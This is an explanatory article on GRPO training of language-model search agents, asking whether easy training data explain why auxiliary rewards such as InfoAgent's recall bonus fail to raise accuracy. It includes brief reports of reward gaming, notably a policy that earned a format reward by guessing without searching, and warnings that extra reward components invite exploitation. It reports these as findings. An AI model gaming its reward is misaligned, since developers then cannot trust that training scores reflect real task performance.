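# Does training-set difficulty decide whether auxiliary rewards help reinforcement learning for language-model agents?

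## How language-model agents are trained with rewards

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score, or reward, depends only on whether the final result is correct. Many researchers add auxiliary rewards, for example for finding a useful document or writing tool calls in the right format, hoping that the model will learn faster or perform better in the end. These additions help in some experiments and change nothing in others. One explanation for the lack of effect is that the training tasks were so easy that the model could learn the skill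 from the correctness reward alone.

### The agent loop

An agent writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it gives an answer or reaches its limit on steps or text. *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey by Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), describes how early agents got this loop from their prompts and how developers now train it into the model.

*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a search agent. The question asks which team a baseball pitcher played for in his major-league debut, without naming him. It says he was born in the 1930s in a Virginia county that Congress returned to the state in 1846 and that was renamed in 1920, and that he once finished third in his league in saves, with nearly twenty. The correct answer is the Cleveland Indians. The agent reasons that it needs to identify the county first, and its search results suggest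 Arlington. It then searches for pitchers born there but gets general lists of Virginians. When it searches for the saves record instead, it finds Roy Face, a relief pitcher born elsewhere, so it returns to the birthplace and rewords its query.

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action. A "rollout" is one complete attempt at a task, including all the reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

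### Imitation first, then reinforcement

A model that has not learned to use a search tool well will seldom reach a correct answer, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce. Most developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example rollouts token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The examples usually come from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 14,000 rollouts that they generated with OpenAI's o3.

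They also tried skipping SFT. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the version with SFT answered 10.0% of questions on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, compared with 3.0% for the version without it. The version with SFT also made more than three times as many tool calls. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's published recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for using SFT, which is that it supplies enough early successes for a sparse reward to reinforce.

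Sang and colleagues point out that complete demonstrations of a long research task are expensive to produce. A model that only imitates them also cannot discover a better route than the one it was shown. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result. In the InfoAgent project, it raised BrowseComp accuracy from 4.7% after SFT to 15.3%.

### How GRPO turns scores into learning

Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* reduces this family of methods to a product of two quantities. One is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make an action more likely. The other is the advantage, a number that measures how good the action was. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

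The most common method for agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same task with one another:

1. Sample a group of G rollouts for one task from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues use 8, and Chang and colleagues use 16 for their search agent.
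2. Score every rollout, which gives the rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_G.
3. Compute the advantage of each rollout i: A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. Attach A_i to every token that the policy wrote in rollout i, and update the weights accordingly, with a cap on how far a single update can push the policy.

A rollout also contains tool results, which the policy did not generate. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that developers mask them out of the update so that the model does not learn to predict web pages.

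Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of +1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.47. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full. With a correctness-only reward, the policy therefore learns only from mixed groups, which have at least one success and one failure. How often a task produces a mixed group depends on how often the policy solves it.

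Dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap between rewards, which matters once rewards can take values between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues calculate that in a group of 16, a single full success among failures and a single rollout with 0.1 of partial credit among zeros both receive an advantage of +3.75. A small grading error can therefore push the model's weights as hard as a real solution. Likewise, an auxiliary reward with a small coefficient can have a large influence in a group where nothing else varies. Chang and colleagues instead subtract the mean and skip the division. In a paired comparison that differed only in this setting, the mean-only run led at every matched evaluation.

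Wolfe notes that GLM-5.2's developers switched from GRPO back to PPO for long tasks, where rollouts of very different lengths are awkward to compare as a group.

### What the rewards measure

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct. For their coding agent, Chang and colleagues run the task's tests at the end and give a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. For a general tool-using agent, they inspect the database that the agent was supposed to change. Search agents answer in free text, so Zhang and colleagues use another language model to compare each answer with the reference answer.

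Any reward added to that is an auxiliary reward. Format rewards, one kind, encourage output that the surrounding software can parse, and *DeepDive* (2025), a project on search agents, uses a strict one. Chang and colleagues removed a format reward for putting the final answer in the required box after the policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching.

A partial-credit reward depends on how much of a task the agent completed, such as the fraction of unit tests that its code passes. In the Rufus-Air search stage, the judge gives partial credit for a list that is partly right. The recall bonus of Zhang and colleagues is similar. They built each question from a known set of entities, so they could reward a failed rollout in proportion to the share of those entities that appeared in it. In the baseball example, a rollout that found Arlington County but never found the pitcher would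 still receive some reward.

Process rewards depend on the quality of the intermediate steps. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes one for search agents that rewards retrievals that bring in useful information, even when the final answer is wrong. The types of reward can overlap. ToRL, a project that Wolfe reviews, deducted half a point for code that would not run, which could count as either a format reward or a process reward. The penalty did not improve accuracy.

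Most efficiency rewards are penalties. DeepDive penalises redundant searches, and Chang and colleagues penalise reasoning answers that run longer than the shortest correct one in the group. These penalties are meant to save time and computing power, so one that leaves accuracy unchanged may have worked as intended, though the same result would count against a recall bonus.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classify the literature similarly in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* but add categories for style and readability. They warn that each added reward component gives the policy something else to exploit, and they say sparse rewards are harder to game because there is less to exploit.

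### Whole rollouts and single steps

A reward can measure progress through a task without being assigned to the steps that made the progress, and the names used in the literature blur this distinction. Zhang and colleagues call their recall bonus a process reward because it reflects progress along the way, but they add it to the rollout's final score, and GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to every token. In a failed rollout that found most of the entities, the search that found Arlington and the detour through Roy Face therefore receive the same advantage. A bonus of this kind does not help solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps deserved the credit.

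Training can also reward each step rather than only the final outcome. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of this for GRPO. A scoring model rates every reasoning step in every rollout of the group. The method normalizes these rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards. If a rollout has three steps with normalized rewards of +1, −0.5 and +0.5, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 1.0, those in the second get 0 and those in the third get 0.5. An outcome reward would give all three steps the same advantage. The method needs reliable step scores, which are much harder to produce than a check of the final answer.

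### Two meanings of difficulty

A training task can be "easy" or "hard" in two senses. Structural difficulty is how many tool calls or search hops a solution needs and how many constraints it must satisfy. Difficulty for the current policy also depends on the model, and its natural measure is the success rate p, the probability that the policy solves the task in one rollout.

Agents usually solve structurally harder tasks less often. *Anchor* (2026) tests agents on 300 generated tasks in manufacturing and purchasing, with difficulty controlled by quantities such as the number of orders and constraints. The share of tasks that coding agents solved at least once in five attempts fell from 70.5% in the easy band to 22.3% in the hard one. For agents that had to work through a web browser, it fell from 46.5% to 7.7%. Structure therefore affects how often agents succeed, but browser agents were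 much less likely than coding agents to solve a task from the easy band.

Stronger agents also lose less performance when a task becomes more complex. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) evaluated web agents on sites with plausible but wrong items. When the number of these items rose from one to three, the computer-use agents from Anthropic and OpenAI kept roughly 90% of their success rate at finding the right item, while the other four agents lost between 26% and 49% of theirs.

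A question can be difficult in structure but easy for the policy, as many are in the training data of Chang and colleagues. Their search questions need several hops, and the agent may make up to 100 tool calls on each. The researchers first removed every question that the policy could answer without tools. Of the remaining questions, the policy solved 31.4% in all eight of its attempts, the easiest result this measure can record, and 15.5% in none.

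Both meanings of difficulty also appear in InfoAgent. On a sample of 800 of its synthetic questions, o3 made an average of 20.3 tool calls, against 9.5 for DeepDive's data, so by that measure they are hard. But for reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 5,700 questions that their fine-tuned model solved in 25% to 75% of four attempts, within a limit of 16,000 tokens, so by success rate they are moderately difficult. The token limit probably also removed many of the longest searches, so the average of 20.3 may not describe the questions used to train the policy. Four attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, because a question with a true rate of 90% still has about a one-in-three chance of landing inside the band.

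Tool-call counts have another weakness as a measure of structure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a comparison of 19 coding agents, finds that rollout length reflects both the difficulty of the task and the capability of the agent. The number of calls o3 makes therefore depends partly on o3's own capability.

Success rates also change during training. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. Its success on test tasks rose from 15.2% to 72.9%, although the chores stayed the same. *DAPO* reports that the number of training problems the policy solves every time keeps growing. Chang and colleagues also saw problems that had produced only failures become solvable. Whether a training set is easy therefore depends on the model and how far its training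 has progressed.

### The question

The claim about easy training data only makes sense if "easy" means that the policy often succeeds. A long task that the policy solves nine times in ten already supplies plenty of successes, however many tool calls each one takes. The benefit of an auxiliary reward is the difference in accuracy on fresh tasks between two copies of the same starting policy, one trained with the outcome reward alone and the other with the auxiliary reward added. Both copies train on the same tasks with the same number of rollouts, and both are scored only on correctness. The training score can't measure this benefit because the auxiliary reward raises it even if the policy learns nothing. The question is whether the benefit shrinks to zero as the success rate on the training tasks rises.

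Zhang and colleagues raised this possibility when their recall bonus failed to improve accuracy. It was one of their two guesses, and the other was that the bonus did not credit the steps that had earned it. A third possible explanation is the number of rollouts per task, since a small group can miss a rare success that a larger one would include. An experiment that separates these explanations has to change the success rate and keep everything else fixed.

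A measure of training-set difficulty also has to account for the success rate on each task, not just the average. The mean success rate is 50% on a training set where the policy always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but it is also 50% on one where the policy solves each task half the time. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, the policy learns nothing from the first set, while the second is close to ideal.

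## The experiment that suggested easy training data make extra rewards redundant

The idea that easy training data can make an auxiliary reward redundant comes from Appendix D of *InfoAgent*, which Zhang and colleagues released in September 2025. Most of the paper is about writing hard search questions and building a good search tool. In the appendix, they describe the experiment with the recall bonus and suggest that the bonus may have failed to improve accuracy because the training set was "relatively simple".

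### Questions with a known list of entities

A typical search dataset records only questions and their answers, so a grader cannot measure how close a failed rollout came. Zhang and colleagues could measure this because they wrote each question from an existing tree of linked entities. They started each tree with an entity from Wikipedia, such as a person or place, then added related entities as branches, and entities related to those, down to a fixed depth. Each link is a fact connecting two entities, such as a player's birthplace. *RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, describes the same process.

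A question uses only part of a tree. The selection algorithm starts with a budget for the number of entities the question may involve. It picks an entity at random and traces its path to the root. If the new entities on that path fit within the remaining budget, it adds the whole path, and it repeats this until the budget runs out. Every selected entity therefore connects to the root, and a question can combine clues from several branches.

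The researchers then obscured the entities so that the agent could not just type a name into a search engine. The baseball question names neither Arlington County nor the pitcher, Bill Dailey. This step can make a question less accurate. For example, Dailey had 21 saves in 1963, which doesn't quite fit the question's "nearly twenty". The agent found him anyway when it added a birth year to its query, and his Wikipedia page named the team he debuted with.

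Zhang and colleagues stored the entities involved in each question and the web address of each entity's source page. They reasoned that an agent must find all of a question's entities to solve it, so the share it has found should measure its progress. A model can sometimes skip a link it remembers from its original training, but this matters less here because only failed rollouts received the bonus.

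### The training run and the bonus

Training started from the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and made five passes over the 5,700 questions that remained after difficulty filtering. Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to encourage the policy to explore new strategies. The main InfoAgent run used these settings, and it also appears to be the version without a bonus.

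To measure recall, the researchers tried three ways of deciding whether a rollout had found an entity:

- look for the entity's exact name in the rollout;
- look for the exact address of its source page;
- ask a small language model, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, whether any snippet or page that the rollout retrieved was relevant to the entity's name.

The reranker's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they worked as a yes-or-no judgment. Zhang and colleagues chose the reranker because it gave more rollouts a non-zero recall than the two exact-match methods did. It was not necessarily more accurate, because a page can be relevant to a name and still lack the fact that the question depends on. Some of the additional credit may therefore have been undeserved.

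A correct rollout earned a reward of 1. A failed rollout earned λ times its recall, where λ is the weight of the bonus. A failed rollout that found three of four entities received 0.375 at λ = 0.5 and 0.675 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0, the reward depended on correctness alone.

The formula in the appendix has an error. It gives the reward as

r = max(r_correctness + λ · r_recall, 1).

As printed, the formula raises every reward to at least 1. Since only failures receive the bonus, every rollout would score exactly 1 and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues say the function is meant to reserve the highest score for correct answers, which requires "min" instead of "max". The mistake is almost certainly only in the text, because the reward curves differ between values of λ, which would be impossible under the printed formula.

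Other researchers have also chosen to give partial credit only to failures. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter agent with a process score that measures progress against a checklist. A successful rollout has already met every item, so additional credit would count the same achievement twice. For failures, the score ranks rollouts by how close they came to success. The bonus in InfoAgent also ranks failures, though it narrows the gap between a good failure and a success.

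### Higher reward without higher accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained models with three values of λ and tested them on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and Xbench-DS, another benchmark for search agents. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
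| Xbench-DS | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

During training, the reward curve for λ = 0.9 stayed about 0.2 above the curve for λ = 0, but the accuracy curves did not differ significantly.

The gap of 0.2 shows that the policy was collecting the bonus. On average, the bonus adds λ × (share of rollouts that fail) × (mean recall of those failures) to the reward. If half the rollouts failed, which is a guess based on how the researchers selected the questions, the mean recall among failures was 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.5), or about 44%. A rare or small bonus therefore does not explain the experiment's failure. However, GRPO can use the bonus to rank failures within a group only if their recall differs, which a high average does not guarantee.

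Zhang and colleagues compare reward and accuracy across the three settings, but not recall. So we can't tell whether the policy didn't learn to find more entities, or found more of them without answering more questions correctly.

All six scores with the bonus are lower than the corresponding scores without it. The average over the three benchmarks is 28.5 without the bonus, and 27.2 and 26.7 for the two models trained with it. The bonus seems to do slight harm, but the evidence is weaker than six independent comparisons would be, because the scores come from only three trained models and every comparison uses the same baseline. The scores also have no error bars, and InfoAgent's own Xbench-DS result is 40.4 in the main text but 40.9 in the appendix.

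*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary between runs. Its best agent averaged 6.2% over four runs on what appears to be BrowseComp, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error of a four-run average is half the standard deviation of a single run, so that agent's individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The largest BrowseComp difference in the InfoAgent experiment is 0.8 points. That experiment makes a large benefit from the bonus unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a one-point gain from a one-point loss.

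### Two explanations that nobody on the team tested

The researchers first suggested a credit-assignment problem. The bonus applied to the whole rollout, so the step that found an entity received no clear positive feedback of its own.

They also suggested that the data were too easy for the bonus to matter. On relatively simple questions, they wrote, the model could already learn most of the skills it needed from the correctness reward.

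Zhang and colleagues described both explanations as assumptions and left the mechanism to future work. They ran neither of two experiments that could help distinguish the explanations. If credit assignment was the problem, attaching the bonus to the search that earned it should raise accuracy on the same 5,700 questions. If easy data was the problem, the original whole-rollout bonus should improve on correctness-only training when both use a harder set of questions.

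Both explanations could be true, or neither. The reranker may have credited entities that the agent had not found. Or finding entities may not have been the main obstacle, if the agent in many failed rollouts already had the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion.

### How easy the training set was

*InfoAgent* describes these questions as "relatively simple", which is surprising because the rest of the paper presents them as unusually hard. There, the evidence is structural difficulty, such as o3's average of 20.3 tool calls. For reinforcement learning, however, Zhang and colleagues filtered the questions by the policy's own success rate, which they say was meant to ensure an "appropriate difficulty" for efficient and stable training.

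The intended difficulty was therefore medium for this policy. This still gives the easy-data explanation some support, because at medium difficulty most groups of 8 rollouts contain both successes and failures, so the correctness reward can provide a training signal. The researchers had selected questions on which that reward should work well, then added a bonus whose main appeal is that it can also provide a signal when every rollout fails.

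It is less certain how well the filter did this, because four attempts are a small sample and a question passed if the policy solved it one, two or three times. A question with a true success rate of p passes with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

| True success rate | Chance of passing the filter |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 19% |

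A question with a true success rate of 5% therefore had almost a one-in-five chance of entering the training set. The effect on the whole set depends on the mix of questions in the original pool. Suppose the pool had nine questions with a 5% success rate for every one with a 50% success rate. About two-thirds of the questions that passed the filter would then be the hard ones, even though every question in the set had an observed success rate between 25% and 75%. On those hard questions, all 8 rollouts in a group would fail about two times in three, so the bonus could often have helped. If the pool was instead full of easy questions, the training set would be easier than the observed rates suggested. Running the 5,700 questions through the starting policy 20 or 30 more times would have shown whether the set was closer to the first case or the second.

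The token limit also made the training set easier. Every training question had a solution that fitted within 16,000 tokens, and training cut off any rollout that ran longer. Zhang and colleagues call this a key limitation on how difficult their training problems could be. The benchmarks are much more demanding. In a separate comparison, a model they fine-tuned on longer rollouts made an average of 37 tool calls per BrowseComp question and exhausted a 32,000-token limit on 80% of the questions. The training set had few or no long searches like these, where partial credit seems most likely to help because an agent can make a lot of progress and still rarely reach the answer.

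There is also reason to doubt that the policy had learned most of what it needed from the correctness reward. After reinforcement learning, InfoAgent still failed about 85% of BrowseComp questions. Zhu and colleagues later answered 30.0% correctly with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Their model had advantages that InfoAgent lacked, including examples from a much larger model and eight successive attempts at each question, with a summary of earlier attempts carried forward. Even so, InfoAgent had much room to improve on the benchmark. The easy-data explanation can still hold if the 5,700 training questions did not require the missing skills, which the token limit makes plausible.

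Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the bonus but used only one training set, so their results can't show how the benefit changes with difficulty.

### Later evidence

Zhu and colleagues reused the question-writing method to produce 33,000 questions, collected rollouts from the open model GLM-4.7, and trained their own models on these rollouts with SFT alone. They left reinforcement learning to future work and did not return to the recall bonus. As of April 2026, Microsoft's code repository for the InfoAgent series listed only these two papers.

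One of their findings bears on what a recall bonus could teach. They collected failed BrowseComp rollouts from three strong open models and asked GPT-5 to classify them. In 83% to 93% of the failures, the agent had planned a line of search and then never followed it. An agent that forgets a planned search will often miss an entity, so these agents seem to have a weakness that a reward for finding entities might correct.

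Other teams have since trained search agents with similar rewards, and one of their methods, E-GRPO, also uses the entities left over from writing the questions. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built 14,000 questions from linked Wikipedia facts and recorded which passages supported each part of the answer. As in InfoAgent, they added a bonus to the reward for the whole rollout. The bonus was 0.25 times the share of the answer's parts for which the agent had retrieved supporting passages.

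This time the whole-rollout bonus helped a little. Across 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks, the share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 39.2% with the outcome reward alone to 41.2%. The average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 51.3 to 52.6. When the researchers instead credited the search that had found the evidence, F1 reached 54.3. This supports the credit-assignment explanation, since the same information helped more when it was used to reward the right step. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the team used the same benchmarks to make decisions during development.

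The two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why InfoAgent's bonus failed. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with groups of 5, gave the bonus to both successful and failed rollouts, and used F1 as the outcome reward, so an answer could be partly right. They also selected questions by structure and did not filter them for a medium success rate. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, 332 had the same answer score for every rollout, so the outcome reward provided no training signal in 43% of groups. A supporter of the easy-data explanation could argue that the bonus helped because the outcome reward so often failed to distinguish between rollouts.

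A further test by the same team counts against that reading. When they restricted the search-level credit to groups in which all rollouts had the same answer score, F1 was 52.1. When they restricted it to groups in which the scores differed, F1 was 54.0, almost as high as with no restriction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from groups where the outcome reward was already providing a training signal. The comparison is imperfect because each restriction also removed part of the total credit and, judging from the sample, groups with differing scores were somewhat more common.

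A developer can also deliberately choose easy tasks and still use a process reward. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report for a 3-billion-parameter model, describes reinforcement learning on tasks with short rollouts and relatively high success rates. Its developers found that a model of this size learned more, and more stably, from such tasks than from harder ones. Performance improved when they trained with both the outcome reward and scores for individual turns, which penalised recurring mistakes such as inaccurate tool calls. The report gives only the gain from both rewards together, so we can't tell how much the turn scores contributed or whether the easy tasks made them redundant.

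## How the success rate limits what an extra reward can add

Zhang and colleagues guessed that correctness alone taught the policy most of what it needed in InfoAgent. For that to happen, GRPO must often draw groups that mix correct and incorrect rollouts. How often it draws them depends on the success rate and the number of rollouts per group.

### How often a group is mixed

Suppose the policy solves a task with probability p, and the developer samples n independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability pⁿ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other group is mixed, so

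signal coverage = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The term comes from *Explore More, Drift Less* by Pu, Li and colleagues (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. With n = 4, the same formula gives a question's chance of passing InfoAgent's difficulty filter.

| Success rate | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
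| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On tasks of medium difficulty, the outcome reward gives the policy something to learn from in nearly every group, even with only 8 rollouts per group. The success rate has to be below about 8% or above about 92% before most groups of 8 contain only failures or only successes.

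These figures apply to a single task. A training set split evenly between tasks with success rates of 5% and 95% has an average success rate of 50%, but only 34% of its groups of 8 are mixed.

A developer can also raise coverage by sampling more. For a hard task pⁿ is negligible, so reaching a target coverage τ requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − τ, which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

At a success rate of 5%, it takes 32 rollouts to have an 80% chance of at least one success. At 1% it takes about 160, and at zero no number is enough. Pu and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate on the hardest tasks with a pilot run of the starting policy. They treat the resulting group size as a rough minimum, since a small pilot gives a noisy estimate. They used groups of 32 and argue that partial credit mostly compensates for groups that are too small. In their tests, cutting the group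 size to 8 changed the final score far more than adding partial credit did.

For a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer groups, which the formula leaves out. Each training step in that project used 2,880 rollouts, 32 for each of 90 tasks. The same number of rollouts would make 360 groups of 8. If every task had a 5% success rate, about 121 of the 360 small groups would be mixed, compared with about 73 of the 90 large ones. A developer with an endless supply of equally hard tasks could therefore get more mixed groups by keeping groups small. Pu and colleagues had only 90 training tasks, so smaller groups would have meant either fewer rollouts or more groups per task.

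Small mixed groups are also noisier. At a 5% success rate, 83% of the mixed groups of 8 contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of the mixed groups of 32. A lone success receives an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of 8, while each failure receives −0.38. Much of the update then depends on one rollout that may simply have been lucky. (Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation gives 2.47 for the lone success. The calculations below divide by n.)

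### What a bonus does in a mixed group

Take a group of 8 rollouts from a search agent. Four answer correctly. Two answer wrongly after finding every entity in the question, and two answer wrongly after finding none. As in InfoAgent, a correct rollout earns 1 and a failed one earns λ times its recall. At λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.415. The advantages are:

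| Rollouts | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.65 |
| Two wrong, full recall | −1.00 | −0.30 | +0.42 |
| Two wrong, no recall | −1.00 | −1.51 | −1.72 |

At λ = 0.5, training still discourages both kinds of failure, but it discourages failures with thorough searches much less. At λ = 0.9, it reinforces a wrong answer, because GRPO assigns the +0.42 advantage to every token the policy wrote in that rollout, making the policy more likely to repeat both the good searches and the bad conclusion. The correct rollouts also lose about a third of their advantage.

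A failed rollout gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's mean. In this group, the full-recall failures do so once λ exceeds 2/3. The threshold is lower on harder tasks because the mean is lower when fewer rollouts succeed. If one rollout succeeds, two fail with full recall and five fail with none, the threshold drops to 1/6. At λ = 0.5, the advantages are then +2.12 for the success, +0.71 for the full-recall failures and −0.71 for the other failures. A weight low enough to avoid reinforcing wrong answers on medium tasks can therefore reinforce them on hard ones. That may be worthwhile if the agent's main weakness is finding entities, but not if it usually finds the evidence and misreads it.

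In a mixed group, the bonus changes the advantages only if at least two failed rollouts have different recall. If there is only one failure, or all the failures have the same recall, the group has only two reward values. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as without the bonus, provided λ is below 1 so that a success still earns more than a failure.

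In a group of 8 attempts, the chance of at least two failures is 96% when the success rate is 50%, 63% when it is 75%, 19% when it is 90%, and 6% when it is 95%. So on tasks that the policy nearly always solves, a bonus for failures can add little, because few groups contain two failures.

On medium tasks, the outcome reward provides a signal in almost every group, but the bonus can also change almost every group. The bonus is redundant there only if the policy learns nothing useful from ranking the failures beyond what it learns from comparing successes with failures. Signal coverage cannot show whether this is true, because it measures how often the policy gets a signal, not which skills the policy learns from it.

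The InfoAgent questions were filtered for medium difficulty, so the bonus probably changed many of the updates. This weakens the simplest version of the claim that easy data explains the result. The explanation would have to depend on which skills the questions required.

### Groups in which every rollout has the same outcome

When all the rollouts fail, only the bonus can distinguish them. Write R_i for the recall of rollout i. Its reward is λR_i, the group's mean is λ times the mean recall, and the standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of recall. The advantage is therefore

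A_i = (λR_i − λ · mean of R) / (λ · standard deviation of R) = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus's weight λ cancels out because the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight failures have full recall, two have half and four have none. Their advantages are +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90, whether λ is 0.9 or 0.01. A tiny weight therefore makes the bonus tiny in groups that mix successes and failures, but in all-failure groups the bonus still determines the whole update. Software usually adds a very small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the weight affects the advantages in all-failure groups only when λ is close to that constant.

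If Zhang and colleagues used the standard normalization, their comparison of λ = 0.5 with λ = 0.9 tested the weight's effect only in mixed groups, because the two settings produce identical advantages in all-failure groups. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantages in those groups proportional to λ.

Partial credit has its clearest advantage in groups where every rollout fails. Scale Labs trained agents on multi-step tasks with a checklist of required steps. In its example, a rollout that completes three of five steps earns 0.6 instead of 0. The company reports that without such credit, most of its training batches would have given no gradient, and so no direction in which to adjust the model's weights. That would require a very low rate of full success, since a single group containing both successes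 and failures is enough to give a batch some gradient.

Pu and colleagues object that partial progress can be misleading, because an agent may complete several steps of an approach that will never work. When a group contains both successes and failures, the successes provide some correction. If every rollout fails, there is no such correction, and the rollout with the most partial credit receives the strongest reinforcement even if its approach cannot succeed.

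When every rollout in a group succeeds, a bonus given only to failures has no effect, since every reward is 1. Many auxiliary rewards also apply to successes, though, and these can still distinguish between the rollouts. Their weight cancels as it does in an all-failure group. AfterQuery's *terminal bench improvement*, a company post about training an agent to use a command line, describes a reward with 80% of its weight on tests passed and 20% on efficiency. When every rollout passes every test, the test part is constant, so under standard GRPO the efficiency part accounts for the entire update.

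Easy training data therefore make some auxiliary rewards irrelevant and others more influential. On a task that the policy solves 95% of the time, two-thirds of groups of 8 attempts contain only successes. A recall bonus for failures then rarely applies, while a reward for short answers can dominate and, if normalized, can cause training to collapse.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Developers want an auxiliary reward that speeds up learning without changing what counts as good behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when this is possible. In one of their cautionary examples, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in small circles because it earned a reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away.

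Their remedy, potential-based shaping, starts by assigning every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The state is everything that matters about the situation so far, and a higher potential should mean more progress. Each step from a state s to a new state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With no discounting, γ is 1 and F is the change in potential. The cyclist can no longer gain reward by circling, because it loses the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it moves away again.

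Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that if an extra reward does not have this form, there is some environment in which adding it makes a worse policy look best. This will not happen in every environment, but a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't rule it out.

For a search agent, a natural potential is λ times the share of entities found so far. If a question has four entities, finding each one earns λ/4. Now apply this to GRPO with a single score for the whole rollout and no discounting. Over T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

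[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When potential-based shaping rewards are summed over a rollout, the intermediate potentials cancel. For a task that ends, the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy also requires the final potential to be zero, so the sum is −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. Every rollout in a group starts from the same question, so shaping adds the same constant to every score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the constant and leaves the advantages exactly as they would have been without shaping.

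The kind of bonus with a general safety guarantee therefore has no effect under whole-rollout GRPO. An auxiliary reward can matter only if it changes the objective or if the training method credits steps separately.

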